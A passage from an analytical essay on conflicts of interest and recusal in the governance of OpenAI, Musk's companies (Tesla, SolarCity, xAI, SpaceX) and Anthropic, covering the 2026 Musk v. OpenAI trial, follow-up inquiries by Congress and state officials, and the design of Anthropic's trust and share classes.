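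However, Altman could have passed on most of what he knew. The disinterested directors could have questioned him before the mediation, set a price range without him and sent another executive, who could then have phoned him with factual questions. He could not easily have passed on his judgment about when to concede and how much. That judgment is probably the most valuable thing an experienced negotiator brings, but it is also what owning $600 million of the other side's shares could bias most. Limiting him to answering the board's questions would therefore have supplied the facts nearly as well and been a better way to negotiate the price.

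The other people in the room offered some protection, depending on who they were. An independent lawyer who reported to the board could have objected to a concession much more easily than an employee who reported to Altman.

The board's reasoning would cause more trouble in a restructuring. A chief executive nearly always knows the most about his company, its investors and its need for money. If that knowledge justifies letting him negotiate despite a conflict of interest, the exception will cover nearly every restructuring.

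### Brockman's stakes

Brockman's largest interest is in OpenAI itself. According to Local News Matters, he testified that his stake was worth close to $30 billion and that he had put in no money to get it. Molo reminded him that his private notes from 2017 had mentioned $1 billion, got him to confirm that he owed duties to the nonprofit, and asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion. Brockman conceded that he had not. The questioning was effective, but a founder paid in shares does nothing wrong merely because they rise in value. The more useful question is what he did when the nonprofit's interests conflicted with the value of his shares.

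He also has interests in OpenAI's partners and in Altman's own investments. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) reports that he has a stake in Helion and owned shares in Cerebras at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company. He testified that he had never hidden the Cerebras shares from Musk and was recused from any decisions about OpenAI's deal with the company, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. In the accounts of that testimony, he did not explain whether his recusal covered the negotiations.

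Brockman and Altman have different incentives when OpenAI buys from a company they partly own. Brockman's stake was about 3.5% of OpenAI, based on its $852 billion valuation during the trial. If OpenAI overpaid a supplier by $1 billion, he would lose roughly $35 million through his OpenAI shares, so he would come out ahead only if he owned more than about 3.5% of the supplier. Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, only an indirect interest through Y Combinator. If the supplier were Helion, he would gain around $300 million from the overpayment and bear very little of the cost.

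The positions are reversed in a decision about OpenAI's structure. If the Foundation had received one more percentage point in the 2025 recapitalization, and the other holders had given it up in proportion to their stakes, Brockman would have lost about $400 million at the value his stake had reached by the trial. He had no board vote to give up by 2025, but an executive with that much at stake would have had to recuse himself from the drafting onward. Nobody has disclosed whether he helped to prepare the plan or negotiate its terms.

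Brockman also had a financial tie to Altman. In 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, Altman gave Brockman a share of his family office that was then worth $10 million. Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, heard about it from Altman and warned Musk that Brockman would have "greater allegiance" to Altman as a result. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks. In court, Brockman would not quite agree that he was loyal to Altman, Khaleej Times reported.

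Ten million dollars is tiny beside $30 billion, so the gift is unlikely to drive Brockman's decisions today. It probably mattered more in 2017, before OpenAI had any equity to offer, although Brockman had also been an early member of Stripe and held shares in it. The tie is a good reason not to count him as disinterested in decisions about Altman's pay, job or possible grant of shares. It also makes him a poor substitute when Altman steps aside. A president would ordinarily take over a negotiation that the chief executive cannot handle, but both men had something to gain in the case of Helion.

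### What directors and experts told the jury

Taylor, OpenAI's chair, gave the main defence of Altman's conduct. He testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. The Journal itself reported that Altman had recused himself from the latest talks between OpenAI and Helion. Taylor has chaired the board since November 2023, so he is well placed to know what Altman told it. But his praise was about disclosure, and a chief executive who discloses everything can still have too large a part in the deal.

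Directors from the earlier board gave a different account. Tasha McCauley testified that they "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. Toner said in a recorded deposition that she had grown used to the board not being informed about things. Most of their complaints concerned safety and oversight. However, one live account, TechYes' *We are going through the removal of Sam Altman from OpenAI* (2026), put Altman's lack of candour about the OpenAI Startup Fund first among the reasons for his firing, which gives the fund more weight than Toner did in her public explanation.

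Altman told the jury that he never received any money from the fund. According to Lopatto, he said he had held the controlling position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and giving it to anyone else would have caused tax problems. That is a plausible reason for the arrangement, but not for failing to explain it to the directors.

Taylor and the former directors could all be right, because they were describing different periods. If so, Altman became much more open about his interests after the board had fired him over candour and then taken him back. OpenAI made the Reddit deal in the later period, under the new board, which knew of his stake and asked him to take part anyway. The directors therefore share responsibility with him for any weakness in how OpenAI handled that conflict.

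David Schizer, a nonprofit-law expert whom Musk hired at $1,500 an hour, had never testified as an expert before. He said that directors owe a nonprofit care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, and that one of their main jobs is to choose and evaluate its chief executive. Based on the facts Molo asked him to assume, he thought OpenAI had departed from customary nonprofit practice in several key areas. He considered it unacceptable for a chief executive to fail to give the board complete and reliable information. He also testified about directors' independence and their relations with the chief executive, but Piedmont Exedra's account does not record an opinion on whether Altman's recusals went far enough.

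OpenAI called its own experts. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, testified that the nonprofit had benefited from forming a for-profit arm, since about $60 million had grown into $200 billion. Daniel Hemel of New York University said that large nonprofits commonly have for-profit affiliates. Both points help justify the structure OpenAI chose, but they don't address whether people who would own shares under it should have helped choose it.

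Altman's general answer was that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself from transactions as appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice. He said he left related-party deals to the boards of the companies involved. His lawyers later called Molo's cross-examination "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" in a brief, Tech Brew reported. Their complaint has some merit because a lawyer's questions are not evidence, but the facts that matter most for recusal came from Altman's own answers.

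### The verdict

On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk had asked for about $150 billion in damages and for the removal of Altman and Brockman. He said he would appeal.

OpenAI won the lawsuit because of the time limit for bringing claims. The court therefore did not decide whether anyone had breached a duty to the charity, whether Altman's recusals were adequate, or whether OpenAI had handled its leaders' conflicts of interest properly.

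A verdict on the merits might not have answered that question either. Musk's claims were about what happened to the charity he had funded, and Molo used Helion and Reddit mainly to suggest that Altman was enriching himself. The recapitalization mattered more to Musk's case, but the judge had limited the evidence about it because Molo told her it was "not a focus of the trial". She complained after Musk's team treated it as the crux of the alleged breach, according to Lopatto and Lawler (2026). The limit made it unlikely that the jury would learn who had recused themselves when OpenAI's board approved the recapitalization.

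### Requests from Congress and the states

On May 8, while the trial was still going on, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about whether people were using money from nonprofits to inflate the value of startups, citing the proposed Helion investment. He asked for OpenAI's conflict policies, all documents since 2015 about the audit committee that reviews directors' conflicts, and a briefing from the company officer who oversees that committee's work. He set a deadline of May 22.

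The letter, which was not a subpoena, asked only for the briefing and documents, although The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* described it as a demand that Altman himself testify. If OpenAI complied, the audit committee's papers would be more informative than anything at the trial, because they could show what the directors knew about Helion and what they told Altman to stay out of. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

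On May 12 ten Republican attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in a letter to apply especially strict scrutiny to OpenAI's filings for a public offering. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*). They also wanted to know more about his 2023 firing and any safeguards against his conflicts. The SEC declined to comment.

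These officials were worried about investors, not the charity. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) quotes them as saying that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares once the company joined the big stock indexes. If Altman caused OpenAI to overpay his own companies, public employees' retirement savings would bear part of the loss.

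The attorneys general also argued that Altman's finances have only limited alignment with OpenAI's because he has no direct equity in the company. OpenAI, by contrast, had treated directors without equity as the safe kind since 2019. Both views are correct, but they apply to different decisions. A large stake would make Altman more careful about what OpenAI pays Helion, but it would also give him a reason to want the Foundation to hold less of the company, or to surrender its special rights, whenever that would raise the value of the other shareholders' stakes, including his own.

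Politics may have influenced the timing of both requests. The Journal noted that Comer had supported Musk's work for the federal government, and Musk's critics say he and other rivals are trying to turn regulators against OpenAI. That is a reason to be cautious about the accusations of self-dealing, but the requests for documents are reasonable whoever makes them.

OpenAI's registration document for a public offering could eventually reveal more than the trial did. When OpenAI filed a confidential draft in June, Fortune (2026) reported that the company wanted the option of going public sooner. OpenAI does not appear to have released a public version since.

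## Restructurings at Musk's companies and at Anthropic

Musk defended his own partial recusal in a Delaware court nearly five years before his lawyer questioned Altman about recusal. Tesla, which he ran, had bought the solar-panel company SolarCity in 2016 while he was SolarCity's chairman. His later mergers of AI companies raised the same kind of conflict, but fewer outsiders could object. Anthropic, by contrast, gave people who own no shares the power to choose most of its directors.

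### Tesla's purchase of SolarCity

When Tesla acquired SolarCity in 2016, Musk owned about 22% of each company and sat on both boards, according to McGuireWoods' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Tesla’s 2016 Acquisition of SolarCity* (2023). Two of his cousins had founded SolarCity and still ran it. His rocket company, SpaceX, had bought SolarCity's bonds.

Someone who owns shares in both the buyer and the seller can gain on one holding what they lose on the other. If they own a fraction *b* of the buyer and *s* of the seller, and the buyer overpays by *D*, they lose *bD* and gain *sD*, for a net gain of (*s* − *b*)*D*. With 22% of each company, Musk would have lost about $22 million and gained about the same amount if Tesla had overpaid by $100 million.

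His shares therefore gave him little reason to want a high price. His main conflict was over whether Tesla should buy SolarCity at all. The stockholders who later sued argued that SolarCity was insolvent. If they were right, he had other reasons to want Tesla to rescue it, including his relatives' jobs there, the SolarCity bonds that SpaceX held, and his own reputation.

Tesla's board began to discuss buying a solar company in March 2015, according to Potter Anderson's *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. S'holder Litig*. In early 2016 Musk proposed buying SolarCity, using an analysis he had asked Tesla's finance chief to prepare. The board turned him down twice before it agreed to look into the idea that summer.

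Musk then stayed out of the Tesla board's votes on the offer, as did Antonio Gracias, an investor who also sat on the boards of both Tesla and SolarCity. But Musk kept discussing the deal with SolarCity's managers and with Evercore, the investment bank advising Tesla's board. The trial judge, Joseph Slights, found that Musk had been more involved than a director with such a conflict should be. Slights also faulted the board for not setting up an independent committee.

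The other directors had still examined the deal seriously. Robyn Denholm, who had no ties to SolarCity, took a leading part in the review. When Evercore found that SolarCity was running short of cash, the board cut its offer by about 10%, from at least 0.122 Tesla shares per SolarCity share to 0.110. It also made the deal conditional on approval by stockholders without a stake in SolarCity, and about 85% of the votes they cast were in favor.

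The stockholders who sued sought more than $13 billion in damages over a $2.6 billion purchase. Tesla's other directors settled, leaving Musk the only defendant. Slights assumed without deciding that Musk controlled Tesla, so he applied the entire fairness test. He found the deal fair, and the Delaware Supreme Court (2023) upheld his ruling nearly seven years after the purchase. Mondaq's *Entire Fairness* notes that the higher court was somewhat dissatisfied with his decision but considered a fair price most important.

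Delaware recommended that a deal with a controlling stockholder have both an independent committee and a vote of the disinterested stockholders. Tesla used only the stockholder vote when it acquired SolarCity. Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Tesla's Acquisition of SolarCity as "Entirely Fair"* reports that the court accepted that a board may have legitimate reasons not to use these protections. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein (2023) made the same point to their law firm's clients in *Entire Fairness Can be Satisfied Without Use of a Special Committee*.

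The deal survived because other people resisted Musk and because the price was defensible, not because his partial recusal was good enough. Slights could also check that price against both companies' stock market valuations. If the price had been doubtful, Musk's calls to Evercore would have been much more damaging, because nobody could have known how much he had influenced the advice the board relied on.

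### X, xAI and SpaceX

In March 2025 Musk's AI company, xAI, bought his social network, X, by issuing shares to X's owners. Musk announced values of $80 billion for xAI and $33 billion for X after subtracting its debt, so X's owners received about 29% of the combined company. Both companies were private and did not have to disclose who had negotiated the deal. xAI had started as a Nevada benefit corporation but had given up that status in 2024.

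SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, again for shares. According to The Next Web (2026), the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at about $250 billion, which gave xAI's owners a fifth of the combined company.

If xAI was really worth $150 billion, the combined company was worth $1.15 trillion and the fifth that went to xAI's owners was worth $230 billion, so SpaceX's owners overpaid by $80 billion. The effect on Musk depends on the difference between his two stakes. If he had owned 40% of SpaceX and 50% of xAI, for example, he would have come out $8 billion ahead. Unlike at SolarCity, even a fairly small difference between the stakes would have been worth billions to him.

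xAI's price was hard to check. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. His decisions at those businesses had therefore helped support the value of the company he was selling. A letter quoted in Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* later questioned why SpaceX had not discussed testing xAI's assets for a fall in value, given xAI's staff departures and Musk's statement that it needed rebuilding.

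SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026). That was over 40% more than the merged company's stated value four months earlier, so SpaceX's earlier investors did well. They could have done better if xAI's owners had received less than a fifth of the merged company.

According to *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (Berg, 2026), Gibson Dunn represented SpaceX and Sullivan & Cromwell represented xAI. Using separate firms is better than sharing one, but lawyers take instructions from their client, and Musk ran both companies. Separate lawyers would be a real protection only if disinterested directors instructed SpaceX's lawyers and could reject the deal. The choice of law firms does not show whether that was the case, or whether Musk abstained.

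Gracias also had a conflict. He has been a SpaceX director since 2010 and runs the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists* describes three leases of AI equipment between Valor and subsidiaries tied to xAI, worth about $20.2 billion in total and all guaranteed by SpaceX or its affiliates. The merger put SpaceX's money behind xAI, which made Valor more likely to be paid on the leases regardless of the price SpaceX paid for xAI's shares. Gracias recused himself from the SolarCity votes in 2016, and he had at least as much reason to do so here.

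Recusal is also less effective when the person who steps aside controls the company. At Tesla in 2016, holders of 78% of the shares could vote against Musk. At SpaceX, he was due to control 85% of the votes after the listing, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*. If he recuses himself there, the remaining directors still know he can replace them.

#### Texas and Nevada

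Delaware courts would probably not apply Delaware's standards to a challenge to the SpaceX deal, because SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024 and xAI was a Nevada company.

Slights made Musk prove that the SolarCity deal was fair. A Texas law enacted in May 2025 instead requires stockholders who sue a listed company's directors to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing breach of the law. Private companies can opt in. The law also lets a listed company bar stockholders from suing on its behalf unless they own a minimum share of its stock, which the company can set as high as 3%. At SpaceX's listing valuation, 3% was worth about $53 billion. Nevada likewise holds directors personally liable only for serious and deliberate wrongdoing.

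The case for these laws is that lawsuits over mergers are slow and often benefit lawyers more than investors. The SolarCity case took years, and the stockholders got nothing from Musk. But the prospect of a fairness trial gives a board a reason to hire independent advisers and to lower the price if those advisers find a problem. Directors who face little risk of such a trial have less reason to insist that Musk stay away from the bankers.

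#### Tesla's stake in xAI

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted on a non-binding proposal that the company invest in xAI. About 1.06 billion votes were in favour and 916 million against, with some 473 million abstentions. Tesla's rules count abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed with about 43% support.

In January 2026 Tesla disclosed an agreement to invest about $2 billion in xAI, even though a stockholder vote on the question had given an unclear answer. The vote was not binding, so the directors were entitled to go ahead. The sum was small for Tesla, carmakers need AI, and Tesla already used xAI's chatbot in its cars. But Musk owned a larger fraction of xAI than of Tesla, so he would gain if Tesla overpaid. The unclear vote made it more important that disinterested directors make the decision and explain it.

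A larger deal may follow. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX had added a sentence to its filing about issuing a significant amount of stock in future transactions, which some observers took as a sign that it would buy Tesla. Tesla's other stockholders would then need directors who could bargain against Musk. They should ask for a committee of independent directors, which Tesla's board did not form when it agreed to buy SolarCity in 2016.

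### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose founders and investors own shares with no cap on returns. It has never had a parent charity with a claim on its profits. Its safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees that holds a single Class T share. The share earns no money, but it gives the trust the right to elect four of the company's seven directors.

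According to Anthropic, the trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time. They serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. In October 2026 one seat was empty, and the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

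Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the number of directors the trust could elect would rise in stages, as time passed and the company raised money, until it reached a majority. Trustees who own no shares can still have conflicts, and two early trustees dealt with theirs by resigning. According to the same account, Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research organisation he led. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left in April 2024 for his government post.

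The rule against owning equity applies to the trustees but not to the directors they elect. This gap is significant because American public companies usually pay directors partly in shares. A director the trust elects may therefore have a financial interest in a sale or restructuring, though a much smaller one than a founder's.

The trustees' power to elect most of the directors also does not let them decide a transaction. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the Class T share carries no votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. If the trustees disliked a merger, they could remove the directors they had elected, but they could not use the share to vote against it.

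The trustees may have other powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, says that the trust gets advance notice of certain key actions. Notice lets trustees object while the board can still change its mind, but a veto would matter far more.

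#### Who can change the trust

The trustees can make most changes to Anthropic's trust by agreement with either the board or the stockholders. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said it included this failsafe because the arrangement was an experiment, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the trust could be useless because stockholders might be able to overrule it whenever they disagreed. The objection is hard to assess without knowing the exact majority they would need. The trust would be quite secure against investors who merely want more profit if the threshold were 90% of the votes, but a few large holders could end it if the threshold were 60%.

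In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post, loops (2026) found that under the published charter, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of other stockholders. The writer inferred that any way of removing the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

The stock offering changed who could overrule the trustees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule them. Both groups know the company well and may care about its mission, but they also own its stock. They could defend the trust by refusing to side with investors against the trustees, but they would have a conflict of interest if the trustees opposed something that would make the founders and employees much richer.

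### The founders' controlling share

Anthropic completed its public offering on November 20, 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion of stock. The offering came with five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Any claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
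| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

Anthropic's single Class F share lets the founders outvote everyone else on any general matter. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that new stock cannot dilute the share and that it disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

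Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Together the seven hold around 10% of the company's equity, so they have about five times the voting power that stake would normally carry. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each of them with about $4 billion, enough to create a serious conflict in many deals.

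The argument for giving the founders control is that outside investors might push Anthropic to release a dangerous model or cut spending on safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The new share gave them no extra claim on profits, and investors in the offering knew the terms. The decision therefore differs in kind from OpenAI's removal of its profit caps, which gave some holders value that had belonged to a charity.

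But control is valuable even without a dividend, and the founders gained a say over their own jobs, future mergers and any plan to weaken the trust. Before the offering, common stockholders elected two directors and investors with preferred shares elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. Now the founders can choose all three. The trust kept its four seats, so existing investors gave up more influence than the trustees did.

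#### Who approved it

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported the plan in August 2026. Delaware requires a company's board to approve a change to its charter before stockholders vote on it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, sat on Anthropic's board. Press coverage of the offering explains what the supervoting share does but does not establish which directors approved it or whether the Amodeis recused themselves.

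The number of directors could have mattered. In early October the board had six members and one empty seat, which the trust had the right to fill. The trust had elected three of the six: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three were the Amodeis and Razavi. According to loops, the chief executive could break a tie.

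If the trust's three directors had opposed the founders' share and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei could have cast the deciding vote on his own control of the company. The protection for disinterested approval in Delaware's section 144 would not have covered that vote, because only one of the four directors without a founder's interest would have been in favour. If both Amodeis had recused themselves, the remaining four directors would have been exactly the ordinary quorum for a board of seven, and the plan would have needed three of their votes.

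There is no evidence that the board split this way, and the three directors may well have supported the plan. But the example shows that while the trust leaves one of its four seats unfilled, its directors can lose a vote to the people they are meant to check, even though the trust has the right to elect a majority.

### Conflicts in Anthropic's ordinary business

Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally requires a company's independent directors to choose its board nominees. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic is a controlled company because of the trust's power. According to KSL, the company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee.

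Anthropic gave outsiders control of the board to make it more independent but, oddly, that control then allowed an executive with about $20 billion of stock to sit on a committee that would otherwise have had only independent members. At OpenAI, by contrast, the agreement with California's attorney general requires independent directors on the equivalent committee. The harm at Anthropic is limited for now because the trust fills four board seats regardless of what Anthropic's committee recommends.

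Even with the exemption, Nasdaq requires the audit committee or another independent group of directors to review deals between the company and its insiders. Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, could run a discussion after the founders leave the room.

Dario and Daniela Amodei's being siblings creates a further difficulty on Anthropic's board, because neither is disinterested when the board discusses the other's pay or a company the other has invested in. Family ties at Anthropic have already affected OpenAI's board, which Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, left after she helped found the competing company. A sensible rule would have both siblings recuse themselves whenever either has a conflict.

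Anthropic's treatment of its business partners is better than OpenAI's 2019 voting rule. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and also own its stock, so they could gain as suppliers from a contract that hurt other stockholders. Their Class N shares carry no general vote, which amounts to permanent abstention. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon has also accepted a 12% limit on its stake. Both companies can still bargain hard over their contracts with Anthropic, and Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

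Rijo also found that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. This could distort a vote meant to show what disinterested stockholders think. If such a vote concerned a deal with him, Anthropic should leave those shares out of the count, even though the charities would receive any profit on them.

When the founders cannot agree, the votes of their founders' share follow the Class A holders, and the founders could promise to let that happen whenever they had a conflict of interest. They would then give up control only over the few decisions where their interests differed from other people's. They would also have to keep their personal Class A shares out of the vote, or they would still have some influence over the result.

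### Recusal, a committee or outside trustees

Recusal works well for a director with occasional conflicts. It takes little effort, and the company keeps the director's knowledge for everything else. At Tesla, it left people who were willing to refuse Musk and then to cut the price. But Musk largely decided how far to withdraw, as Altman may have done with Helion, and neither board put someone else in charge of keeping the conflicted director away from the talks.

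An independent committee can do that. If it hires its own bankers and lawyers before anyone discusses a price, they and the conflicted director have no reason to talk to each other. A court can also question the committee's members about why the company accepted the terms. For a one-off restructuring, a committee is the best of the three designs because it can refuse the whole plan, rather than just vote on what the managers have prepared.

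The full board usually picks the committee's members, though, and they may be reluctant to start a conflict. At SpaceX they would also owe their seats to Musk. He could respect a refusal, but each member would know they might lose their seat for voting against him.

Outside trustees address that problem, because a director chosen by people without shares can vote against the founders and expect to keep her seat. The trustees don't need to understand every deal or even hear about it in time, as long as they choose directors who will ask the right questions. Of the three designs, only this one still helps when nobody has noticed a conflict, because it doesn't depend on disclosure.

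Anthropic's arrangement depends heavily on its trustees. The company's founders helped choose the first ones, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Trustees with no financial interest in a deal also have no financial reason to catch a bad one, as at Sibley Hospital.

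Investors have the opposite worry, that trustees will do too much. In a paper described by Fortune (2026), the Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter warn that people who can override investors without bearing the cost may pursue the mission in ways that damage the business. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream maker whose independent board fought its parent company, Unilever. The warning is fair but applies less to Anthropic, where the trustees act mainly through directors who must also consider stockholders' interests.

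The designs can work together. If the founders wanted to buy out the trust, merge Anthropic with another company or increase their own voting power, the four directors whom the trust elects would be the obvious committee to negotiate with them. These directors would need their own advisers and, ideally, would hold no stock. The founders would need to stay out of the committee's work from the first proposal, which Musk and Altman found hardest to do.
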